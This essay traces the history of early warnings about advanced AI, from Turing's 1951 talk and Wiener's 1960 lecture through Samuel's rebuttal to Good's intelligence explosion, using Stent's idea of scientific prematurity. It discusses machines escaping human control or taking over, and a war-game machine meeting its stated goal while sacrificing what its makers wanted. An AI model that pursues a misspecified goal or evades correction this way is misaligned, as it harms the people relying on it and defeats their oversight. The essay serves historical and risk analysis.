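# Why early warnings about advanced AI risk were dismissed as premature

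## What makes a scientific claim premature

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that equals or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In 1951, before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence", Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned on the radio that such machines might escape human control. Scientists and outsiders repeated the warning from 1960 on, and AI researchers usually replied that it was wrong or came too early. As of December 2026, it is still unsettled whether the gravest warnings are true, so nobody can judge those replies by how things turned out. One can still ask what "too early" meant, and whether the people who said it had good reasons at the time.

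The warnings vary a good deal in tone and detail. Nearly all of them rest on the same three claims:

- people can build machines that surpass them in intellectual ability;
- the goals of those machines may differ from what their makers want;
- people may then be unable to correct the machines or stop them.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. The machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would soon outstrip human powers, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another BBC talk that year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked. He expected the danger, if it came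 at all, within the next thousand years, and did not discuss what goals the machines might have.

It is debatable how seriously Turing meant this warning. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads both talks as satire of intellectuals who feared for their position, and reads Turing as believing that the machines were a real possibility and rather looking forward to them. Even a listener who took every word literally in 1951 had no particular reason to act right away, because the danger was expected some time in the next thousand years.

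### Stent's criterion and the case of DNA

Historians and scientists had long called certain discoveries "ahead of their time". In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent tried to define the phrase, after a microbiologist complained about an omission in a history of molecular genetics he had published some years earlier. The history left out Oswald Avery, whose group at the Rockefeller Institute in New York had shown in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary traits. Stent agreed that he should have mentioned Avery, but he denied that the field had grown out of Avery's proof. He called the proof premature because geneticists had known of it for years and had not been able to do much with it.

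Stent saw that saying a discovery was ignored because it was premature explains nothing if "premature" just means "not appreciated in its day". He wanted a test that didn't depend on how people received the discovery, so he called a discovery premature if no chain of "simple logical steps" links what it implies to canonical knowledge, meaning what researchers generally accept at the time.

His main example is Avery's work on the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Its normal form, the S strain, has a smooth capsule of complex sugars that protects it from an infected animal's defences. A mutant form, the R strain, has lost the ability to make the capsule and is comparatively harmless. Avery and his colleagues Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty added an extract from S cells to R cells, and some of the R cells regained the ability to make the capsule. Something in the extract had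 transferred a hereditary trait from one strain to the other. The group purified the substance responsible and identified it as DNA.

The obstacle to the idea that DNA had to do with heredity came from chemistry, not from hostility among biologists. Friedrich Miescher had found DNA in cell nuclei in 1869, and by the 1920s biologists knew that it was a major component of chromosomes. But until well into the 1930s, chemists generally thought DNA was a small molecule made of just four units, one of each of its four nucleotides (the tetranucleotide hypothesis). When they realised in the 1940s that DNA molecules were enormous, many of them kept the block of four and supposed that the molecule repeated it from end to end.

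If each of *n* positions in a chain can hold any of four nucleotides, there are 4ⁿ possible chains, or more than a million with only ten positions. But if the four nucleotides must repeat in one fixed order, only one chain of any given length is possible, the same in a pneumococcus as in a horse, so the molecule cannot carry a message. DNA looked like a monotonous building material, similar to starch or cellulose. Proteins differed greatly within and between organisms, so biologists usually assumed that the genes in the chromosomes were protein.

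The chain of reasoning breaks at the chemistry of DNA. If DNA gives a cell its capsule, then DNA molecules must differ from one another in some way that matters to the cell, but accepted chemistry held that they were all alike. Avery knew this, and wrote that if his results held up, nucleic acids must have a biological specificity whose chemical basis nobody had yet determined. Six years later, twenty essayists surveyed the first half-century of genetics for a jubilee symposium. Only one, a colleague from the Rockefeller Institute, gave Avery's discovery more than a passing reference, and he doubted that the DNA had been pure. H. J. Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, wrote about the nature of the gene without mentioning Avery or DNA.

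By that time Erwin Chargaff at Columbia University had removed the obstacle. He measured the four nucleotides and found that they need not occur in equal amounts and that their proportions vary between species, so DNA might not be monotonous after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase let a virus infect bacteria and found that at least 80 percent of the viral DNA entered the cells, while at least 80 percent of the viral protein stayed outside. This changed opinion immediately. Within months biologists were speculating about a genetic code, and James Watson and Francis Crick had set out to find the structure of DNA, which they published in 1953.

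The 80 percent figures support Stent's case more than he claimed. Up to a fifth of the viral protein could have entered the cells, so a sceptic who had worried in 1944 about traces of protein in Avery's extract had no obvious reason to find the 1952 experiment cleaner. If it persuaded people anyway, a likely reason is that they could now see how DNA might carry genetic information, which they could not in 1944.

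### Premature claims that may be false

Is all this just hindsight? Stent thought not, and to prove it he applied his criterion to claims that were unresolved as he wrote.

In the early 1960s, some experimental psychologists reported that memories could be transferred between animals. They trained an animal at a task, injected or fed an extract of its tissues to an untrained animal, and reported that the recipient had acquired some of the training. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the results, and Stent allowed that they might not be true. He was interested in why few neurophysiologists had bothered to check, although a memory molecule would have been a major discovery. He explained that the theory, "whether true or false, is clearly premature". Nothing then known about the organisation of the brain showed how nervous information could get into a nucleic acid or a protein and out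 again, so even a neurophysiologist who confirmed the results could not have connected them to existing knowledge.

Stent's other current example was extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to perceive or influence things without any known physical means. In the summer of 1948, he heard two biologists, Salvador Luria and R. E. Roberts, argue about it at Cold Spring Harbor. Roberts thought that ESP had not been fairly considered, and that experiments with molecular beams might test it better than the card-guessing experiments then popular. Luria replied that no scientist should even discuss such rubbish, which contradicted elementary physics and which supposedly only specially gifted people could produce. Roberts called that attitude bigoted, and Stent thought at the time that both men were right.

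Roberts wanted pursuit, which means investigating a claim because it is worth testing, without accepting it as true. Stent eventually decided that pursuing ESP would have been a waste of effort, based on an argument he found in a book review by C. West Churchman, a colleague at Berkeley. Parapsychologists could point out that their experiments had undergone more critical scrutiny than any others in psychology, and that scientists had accepted many other phenomena on weaker statistics. But nobody had a hypothesis about how ESP worked, so nobody could say which results only ESP would explain. A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that the result is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a hypothesis has too little content to make any result likely or unlikely, even very good data cannot support it much.

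Stent answered the charge of hindsight with these two cases, but only by separating prematurity from truth. People can apply his criterion in the present because they don't need to know whether the claim is true. He counted as premature both Avery's claim, which was true, and the memory experiments, which he thought were quite possibly worthless. People who call a claim premature in this sense are describing how it relates to other knowledge at a certain date. They have neither conceded that it will be vindicated nor given a reason to think it false.

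### The defence of rejection

One might suppose that better scientists, with more open minds, would have taken up Avery's finding at once. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued against this view from an unusual position, since the neglected discovery he had in mind was his own. (Polanyi was by 1951 a professor at Manchester and a regular on the panel of The '51 Society, the programme that broadcast Turing's heretical talk.)

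Between 1914 and 1916 Polanyi published a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He assumed that the force on a molecule depends only on its position, regardless of whether other gas molecules are present. He had strong experimental evidence, but the leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed his career would have ended if he had kept defending it and had not also managed to publish more palatable work. Physicists had just discovered how large a part electrical forces play in the structure of matter, and they inferred that adsorption must be electrical too. They could not reconcile an electrical attraction with Polanyi's assumption that other gas molecules make no difference. In the 1930s a new theory of the forces between molecules, based on quantum mechanics, made it conceivable that gases behave as Polanyi's experiments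 had indicated. By then his theory was so thoroughly discredited that nobody rediscovered it until the 1950s.

Polanyi later called this a miscarriage of the scientific method, but an unavoidable one. Scientists need a shared view of the nature of things to work together, and they must presume that evidence against this view is mistaken, even when they can't say what is wrong with it. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) gave the practical reason. Journals constantly receive papers from cranks, frauds and bunglers, and editors can keep them out only by requiring papers to be plausible in light of current knowledge. This rule will sometimes also exclude a scientist like Polanyi.

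The physician and historian of science Ernest Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, took up this defence in reply to a writer who had complained that science dismisses minority views automatically. Hook also adjusted Stent's definition. He replaced "discovery", which implies truth, with claim or hypothesis, and specified that the accepted knowledge is that of a field. He held that scientists do right to reject or ignore premature claims, however eminent the claimant, until supporting work of a different kind appears. He stood by this even for claims that later proved correct, such as the chemist Ida Noddack's 1934 suggestion that Enrico Fermi had split the atomic nucleus, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Anyone advancing a premature claim should look for the missing connection to accepted knowledge or, if the trouble is that others cannot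 repeat the result, find out why.

Hook also describes cases in which the dissenter was wrong. When Martin Fleischmann announced that he had produced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and almost all failed. When the chemist Linus Pauling recommended huge doses of vitamin C against cancer, researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran trials and found no benefit. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS, which implied that costly measures against the virus were unnecessary. The South African government acted on this view, which led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths, according to an estimate Hook cites.

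These cases don't fully support Hook's conclusion, though. Other scientists tested the claims about cold fusion and vitamin C and the claims failed, which is a reason to test strange claims rather than ignore them. The case for ignoring them has to rest on Polanyi's argument that there are far too many to test. Judging that argument requires knowing how many premature claims are true and how much work it takes to check one, and nobody in the debate supplied either number. The famous examples can't be used to estimate how many are true, because people remember Avery and Polanyi for having been right, and nobody knows about the true claims that were ignored and never rediscovered.

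### Doubts about the criterion

*Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002) collects responses to Stent's proposal from more than twenty scientists, historians and philosophers, who disagreed about it. Some expressed scepticism even in their chapter titles. Mary Jo Nye subtitled her chapter on Polanyi's adsorption theory "How Premature?", and Nathaniel Comfort asked whether the geneticist Barbara McClintock's work on controlling elements was a premature discovery or a "stillborn theory".

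The the phrase "simple logical steps" leaves unclear how many steps are allowed and who must find them simple. Avery was one assumption short of a connection, and he wrote the assumption down in his paper. A reader could take it as a dead end or as a prediction to test. Stent's own memories make the difficulty worse. He had joined a group working on bacterial viruses in 1948, and he often wondered what his career would have been like if he had been astute enough to infer from Avery's result, four years before Hershey and Chase, that DNA must be the genetic material of those viruses too. It would be strange to regret this if nobody could have built on Avery's finding. A defender of Stent can answer that guessing where the genes are is easier than understanding how DNA could serve as genes, and that only the guess was open to him in 1948. That may be right, but it would mean that some of the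 steps were available and that prematurity is a matter of degree.

A claim can also be premature in one field and not in another at the same time, so anyone who calls a claim premature should name the field. In Hook's account of the reception of Avery's work, other microbiologists quickly repeated the transformation in further species of bacteria. The result connected well enough with what they knew for them to build on it. Protein chemists, including an eminent colleague of Avery's, objected that a little contaminating protein might be causing the transformation, although enzymes that destroy protein left the effect intact. Most geneticists studied higher organisms and had no biochemical training, so they could not judge the dispute and neither accepted nor rejected the claim.

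Some critics doubted that Stent had the right explanation for the delay at all. *Forsaking your own* (2025), a paper on delayed recognition in science, notes that H. V. Wyatt had answered Stent in 1975 by giving purely technical reasons for the slow response to Avery. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004), in a letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery*, listed Avery's among the cases of "alleged" resistance and mentioned a long debate with Stent about it. Lederberg did accept the standard story about Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity in peas lay unused from 1865 until 1900. For Stent this was prematurity again: in 1865 biologists knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to Mendel's discrete hereditary units, and by 1900 they had seen chromosomes divide. (Some historians now doubt that biologists ignored Mendel in the 1860s in the first place.)

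There is an older and less flattering account of such delays. The sociologist Bernard Barber published a paper in *Science* in 1961 on resistance, which here means opposition to a claim for reasons that include more than the evidence. People had often studied how churches and ideologies resist science, Barber observed, and had paid much less attention to scientists who do it. According to *Forsaking your own*, Barber traced the resistance to these sources:

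- conflict between the new idea and the science in vogue;
- professional specialisation;
- the discoverer's standing in the social system of science.

All of these appear in the cases above. Polanyi's theory conflicted with the electrical physics of the day. Specialisation kept most geneticists from judging Avery's chemistry. As for standing, people have blamed Mendel's neglect on his position as a modest monk in a remote monastery, and Stent's correspondent thought Avery suffered for being quiet and self-effacing.

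Stent rejected modesty as the explanation for his own examples. He had a point about Avery, whose finding people discussed widely but could not use. But the two accounts are compatible, and conflict with prevailing science is close to what Stent meant by prematurity. They differ on what a critic may reasonably hold against a claim. A careful reader may give weight to a missing link to accepted knowledge, because that is a fact about the claim itself. The claimant's rank or department bears on the truth only indirectly, as a rough guide to competence. Critics will often have both kinds of reason and mention only the respectable one, so the historical record seldom shows how much each counted.

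### Warnings are not discoveries

So far "premature" has meant unconnected to accepted knowledge. In ordinary speech, and in most replies to warnings about AI, it means that it is too early to act. A claim can be premature in one sense but not the other. Astronomers are confident that the Sun will slowly brighten until the Earth is uninhabitable. Accepted physics supports every step of that prediction, but nobody needs to act on it this century. Sailors could protect themselves from scurvy with lemon juice more than a hundred years before anyone knew what a vitamin was. Action was already overdue, even though they had no theory connecting the juice to the disease.

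A warning can be called premature because the danger is far off or because the reasoning behind the warning is loose. These two senses are easy to confuse, and critics who confuse them may wrongly treat a distant danger as proof of loose reasoning, or a gap in the reasoning as proof that there is plenty of time.

The defence of neglect that Polanyi, Stent and Hook offered concerns discoveries, and it relies on the fact that a discovery can be taken up later. When geneticists passed over Avery's work, they lost some years, but DNA's role in heredity did not change, and anyone could return to the question with better tools. A warning, by contrast, is a forecast that harm will probably follow if people build a certain thing without taking certain precautions, and it may come with a deadline. If the danger is 30 years away and preparation takes 20, preparation has to begin within 10 years, so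 a proof that turns up in year 15 is five years late. Turing gave an upper limit of a millennium for the time until the danger arrives, but said nothing about how long preparation would take.

A rough calculation shows what else is in play. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm, *e* the share of that harm which precautions taken now would prevent, and *C* their cost. On a simple expected-value view the precautions are worth taking if

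*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

If a harm of 1,000 units has a 2 percent probability and precautions would avert a quarter of it, they reduce the expected harm by 5 units. Precautions that cost 1 unit are then worth taking, even though the warning is 98 percent likely to be wrong. People can therefore have reason to heed a warning without believing it, which is very different from the situation of a geneticist in 1944.

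The same formula also lends the critics considerable support. People who prepare for a machine that nobody yet knows how to build may well prepare for the wrong one, in which case *e* is close to zero and waiting is sensible. This may be much of what people mean by "too early". And if *H* can be as large as one likes, almost any alarm will pass the test, however flimsy *p* is. That makes Polanyi's problem with the cranks worse, because a society that tried to act on every conceivable catastrophe would run out of money and attention long before it had dealt with them all.

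People can't always tell afterwards whether a warning was right. If a community heeds a warning and the precautions work, the harm doesn't occur, and the outcome looks the same as that of a false alarm, where the danger was absent or far smaller than stated. Programmers spent years repairing two-digit dates before 1 January 2000, little went wrong on the day, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. If the community never builds the technology it was warned about, the forecast goes untested. Only a miss, a real danger whose warning nobody acted on, tends to leave clear evidence, and that evidence comes too late to prevent the harm.

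People who receive a warning can try to refute it, defer action on it or neglect it, and the differences matter when judging their response. A refutation claims that the warning is false, and its merit is that others can check it. Avery's colleague attempted one by pointing to the protein that might be in the extract. A critic who defers grants that the warning may be true but holds that it is too early to act. That position depends on a view about *T* and *L*, or about how little anyone could usefully do now, and critics who defer seldom spell that view out. Neglect means not engaging at all, which is how most neurophysiologists responded to the memory experiments. A scientist may have excellent reasons for working on something else, but neglect gives the person who issued the warning nothing to answer or learn from. Lederberg thought it worse to be ignored than to be disputed.

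## Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 and Arthur Samuel's refutation

The machines Turing discussed in 1951 were imaginary, but by the end of the decade a real computer had learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat the man who programmed it, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Norbert Wiener took that program as the starting point for the next warning. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation at a Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960. Four months later *Science* printed a rebuttal by Samuel.

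### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by rejecting both parts of an objection he expected to meet. Many people believed that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in, and they concluded that people can always step in and change what a machine is doing.

His evidence against the belief came from machines that learn. The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move by fixed weights for such things as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. Human opponents find such a program rigid, and a trick that beats it once will beat it again. A learning program also stops from time to time to go over the record of past games, works out which weights would have fitted the won games best, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this a checkers program could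 beat its programmer, although it was still clumsy in the end game, and that people who had played against it found it original. Chess programs were only fair amateurs. Some of his friends expected master play within 10 to 25 years, and Wiener declined to guess. (The friends did well: Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, reached a master's rating in 1983.)

Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it did so. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the nerves no longer carry signals about where the limbs are. The operator is likewise able to switch the machine off but lacks the information needed to know when to do it.

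Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out, cannot make it stop, and is close to drowning when the master returns. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library first. In the industrial version, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

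The broom and the factory both carry out their instructions, so the last part of Wiener's argument concerns the misspecified goal, an objective that differs from what the machine's makers want. In his most serious example, he thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to train on war games, which need rules for deciding who has won. If the rules leave out something the country cares about, such as national survival, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices it. Wiener therefore warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

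Most warnings about advanced AI assume that machines will surpass people in intellect. Wiener's argument only requires machines to be faster than people at a particular task, as many already were in 1960. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, cites Turing and Wiener for their early warnings and identifies Wiener's concern as the purpose put into the machine.

Wiener also made a weaker argument. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. He added that as machines improved, the machine takeover imagined by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason to expect a checkers program to have any.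 Readers who remembered the article for its comparison with slaves would have missed its better argument about war games.

Wiener also said very little about what to do. He wrote that scientists should use their imagination to examine where the new techniques might lead, and should not assume that faster progress is always better. But he proposed no test, rule or line of research, so even a computer scientist who was fully persuaded had no specific change to make.

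### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who called his answer to Wiener "A Refutation", was better placed than almost anyone to reply. *Arthur Samuel*, an obituary in *AI Magazine*, credits him with the best work from 1949 through the late 1960s on making computers learn from experience.

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's refutation. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie. It doesn't work by magic, it has no will, and, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer laid down. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

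Samuel's refutation works well against Wiener's passage about slaves, since nothing in a 1960 program corresponded to a slave's wish to be free and Wiener had not explained where such a wish would come from. It is a poor answer to his examples of the war game and the bottle factory, in which machines do harm by following their instructions.

For example, suppose a bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10, and the market takes 60,000 bottles a month. A factory that makes exactly 60,000 earns a profit of $2,400 a month. If the owner instead programs it to make as many bottles as it can, and it makes 120,000, it takes in $6,000 a month, spends $7,200 and loses $1,200. After six months the owner has lost $7,200 and has 360,000 unsold bottles. The factory did only what the owner programmed it to do. The owner wanted profit but programmed the factory to maximize output, which increases profit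 only up to 60,000 bottles a month.

Samuel's word "intentions" could mean either what a programmer wants or what a programmer writes down. His claim is true of the written instructions, but a machine that follows them can still bankrupt its owner. It is false of what the programmer wants, because a program with a bug follows its instructions and does something the programmer didn't want.

A more relevant reply would have been that the owner will look out of the window, see the bottles and stop the machine. That is often true, and a bottle factory may need no other protection. But it depends on how quickly a particular machine does damage and how quickly people notice, which was the question Wiener had raised.

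The psychologist Ulric Neisser shared Samuel's premise that computers lack a human will, but he saw this as a large part of the danger, where Samuel had found it reassuring. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, quotes Neisser as saying that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But computer intelligence, he argued, has no emotional basis and is "shallowly motivated". This doesn't matter in technical work, where success is easy to define, but it matters a great deal in military, moral and government decisions, which people judge by many subtle standards at once. We expect a human official to do the right thing even in circumstances that nobody foresaw, while a computer can deal only with those its programmer anticipated.

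### What the checkers program showed

Samuel's own checkers program was the obvious test of the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, listed what he had supplied: the rules of the game, a general idea of what to aim for, and some features of a position that might matter. The features overlapped, and he knew that others were missing. He did not know, and had not told the program, how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad for the player.

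A program of this kind rates a position by multiplying each feature *f* by a weight *w* and adding up the results:

*V* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₙfₙ*

A game of checkers offers some 10⁴⁰ possible choices, far too many to search, so Samuel's program looked only a limited number of moves ahead. It rated the positions at that point and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program. One learning routine stored positions the program had met, with their outcomes, and another improved how it rated positions. After 8 to 10 hours of machine time, the program played better than Samuel did.

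Samuel put the final weights into his checkers program only in the sense that someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has written down everything that follows from them. He couldn't have written the weights himself. Donald Michie, who ran AI research at Edinburgh, judged in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that the program eventually reached the level of a good county player, far above Samuel's own. He added that this helped to discredit the "cruder" forms of the belief that a machine's output can contain only what people have already supplied. The word "cruder" leaves room for a careful version, in which the output follows from the instructions and the data. That version is true, but it doesn't help anyone foresee the output, and Wiener was worried about consequences that people fail to foresee.

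According to Burck, Samuel said the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds a detailed and unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He said it used no techniques unknown to people. Samuel meant this to show that the computer was not superior to man in general, but it also supports Wiener's point about speed, since someone who needs years to check an analysis cannot veto it within seconds.

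The program gives Wiener's warning much less support on goals. In checkers, success means winning under the rules, which is exactly what the player wants, so the program could not win in a way its owner would regret. In *God and Golem, Inc*, a book with a preface dated August 1963, Wiener discussed Samuel's program by name and defined learning as improvement by some "criterion of merit", which is easy to state for a game. In 1960, Wiener had only fables and thought experiments to show what happens when people state the criterion wrongly. Researchers have since recorded many such cases in trained AI systems, but a sceptic at the time could fairly say that nobody had seen one. The program was also still modest at the one game it played. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported on a much improved version in 1967 but conceded that it could not outplay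 the masters.

By Stent's criterion, therefore, only part of the article was premature. The warning about misspecified goals was not, because every programmer knew that computers carry out mistaken instructions just as they do correct ones, and the war game is only a step or two of reasoning from there. The warning that machines would come to dominate people was premature, since nobody could explain how a program might come to have ambitions. Samuel refuted the premature part and, judging by the passage quoted above, thought he had dealt with the whole article.

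By 1964, again according to Burck, Samuel had a broader argument. He expected programs to modify their own rules and machines to design more powerful machines, the starting point for the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good would soon describe. But he argued that machines could do none of this until people had shown them how, which people could do only by understanding more than the machines did. He concluded that human control would grow along with the machines' abilities.

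Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of the people who built it. He thought such a machine about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night, because so little was known about how the brain's cells connect. Burck added that others had estimated the cost at more than $1 quintillion, assuming 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of ten billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of the printed estimate and less than half of what the United States went on to spend on the Apollo programme.

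Not knowing the wiring was a much better reason for doubt than the price. Programmers in 1964 wrote nearly every rule by hand, so it was natural to think they had to understand thinking before they could build a machine that did it. But the article also describes the Perceptron, a machine built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that strengthened its own connections when it recognised a letter correctly. The leading AI systems of 2026 descend from machines like that, and their builders got them to work without first understanding how thinking works. Samuel's own program, which learned its own weights, had already been a small step in the same direction.

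### Fear of automation

The exchange took place amid widespread anxiety about computers. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In 1961 *Life* magazine ran a long feature on computers that outdid people at work and might soon outthink them. Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* describes the feature as unsettling reading. Burck divided the public's fears into three: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that most people would feel humiliated, and that people would let them make decisions that people ought to make themselves.

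Unemployment drew the most attention. According to The New York Review of Books, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that automation was a radical break with earlier mechanisation and that its effects already showed in the high unemployment figures. By the time this summary appeared, unemployment had fallen below 5 percent for the first time since 1957, and later in the decade it fell below 4 percent.

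Wiener had made forecasts of this sort himself. In 1949 he drafted an essay for *The New York Times*, which never ran it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes its prediction of an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" in factories without workers. In the same draft he made his point about goals, that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. In the preface to *God and Golem* he still called unemployment from automation a vital difficulty of modern society. So the public heard two warnings from Wiener, and the one about unemployment, which people could check within a few years, soon looked wrong. That would have been a natural, if not quite fair, reason to discount his warning about goals.

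AI researchers also faced opponents who objected to the very idea of an intelligent machine. In 1960 Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, which did research largely for the US Air Force, catalogued these hostile attitudes. He believed that the hostility was holding research back, and he asked the doubters to tolerate the work even if they expected it to fail. According to Burck, many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain.

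A researcher in this position had to persuade one audience that machines could be intelligent and another that they would never get out of hand. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, addressed both audiences when he wrote that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But reassuring the frightened that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" meant agreeing with the sceptics, who used the same doctrine to argue that machines could never be original.

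IBM also sold computers, and in 1960 a newspaper reported that the company's experts had said electronic brains were no threat to man's world. Barber would have counted this commercial interest as a possible source of resistance. We can't tell from Samuel's words how much it influenced him, and his argument would have the same gap if someone with no stake in computers had written it.

While some critics of the computer predicted mass unemployment, David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler warned in *Science* that people were giving computers problems whose important parts nobody had managed to specify. Their example was a computer that routes a highway by physical factors alone, without accounting for how ugly the result may be. They also worried that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge. Burck thought they had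 a valid point but complained that they relied on supposition rather than experience. He was confident that people would heed such warnings, and that any company that let a machine do its thinking would lose out to competitors.

The point about competition holds for bottle makers. If one goes bankrupt pursuing a foolish target, the others learn from it and customers still get their bottles. But there is no competitor to take over after a nuclear war, which was Wiener's main example.

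### Samuel's verdict in 1981

Samuel returned to the subject two decades later, when he was at Stanford. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on a paper Wiener had written in about 1952 and found it level-headed on the whole. But he wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he thought it ironic that Wiener did not live to see his fears prove largely unjustified.

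The word "paranoid" is hard to reconcile with the interview Wiener gave about three weeks before his death in March 1964, published in *U.S. News & World Report* as "Machines Smarter Than Men?". Asked about robots taking over the earth, he called the idea science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine. He blamed laziness and the worship of gadgets for most of the danger, and thought anything he could say about computers with memories made of gene-like substances would be "hopelessly premature". He did repeat the argument about war games, and said people needed systems to tell them what would happen if they pushed the button, and when not to push it.

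Samuel had better grounds for saying the fears were unjustified. By 1981 no machine had escaped human control in the way Butler imagined, automation had not put most people out of work, and computers were doing a great deal of good. Samuel noted that the fully automatic factory still did not quite exist.

Wiener's central warning, however, applied only to learning machines that pursue a stated goal too fast for people to intervene, and in 1981 hardly anyone had put a learning machine in charge of anything important. The nearest thing to a test had come from missile-warning computers, which followed fixed rules. In November 1979 a training tape, loaded by mistake, made American screens show a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused a similar false alarm. Both times officers checked other sensors and stood the forces down. The episodes somewhat support Samuel, because people intervened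 in time, but they also make it difficult to call Wiener's worry paranoid.

Samuel also quotes a passage from the early 1950s paper in which Wiener wrote that machines were far less complex than the brain, so their dangers were not those of an independent will but of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener had thus granted that machines have no will, and still seen a danger, some eight years before Samuel made the same point against him in *Science*. Samuel then explained that Wiener could not have foreseen how complex computers would become, with a million circuit elements on a single chip now in prospect. He offered this as a correction to Wiener's technical forecasts, but it also meant that one of Wiener's reasons for calm in the early 1950s, the simplicity of machines, was disappearing.

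## The 1972 meeting that judged it too early to act

Samuel expected people to teach machines to design better machines one day, and he thought people would stay in control because they would have to understand the process first. I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, expected this too, but concluded that machines would far surpass human intelligence. In June 1972, ten men, nine of them with a background in machine intelligence, met on Lake Como to discuss where the work might lead. Good's argument was on their reading list. They listed dangers, some of them grave, but signed a statement that did not call for any action.

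### The intelligence explosion

The main idea dates from the 1950s. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

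Three years later Good wrote that he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage.

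The version that people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines are better designers still, and they design even better ones.
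4. Ability therefore grows rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step may fail because nobody manages to build the machine, or because building it takes centuries. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined Good's argument premise by premise in *The Singularity*. He thought the main obstacle was software, since faster computers would not help much until somebody found the right algorithms.

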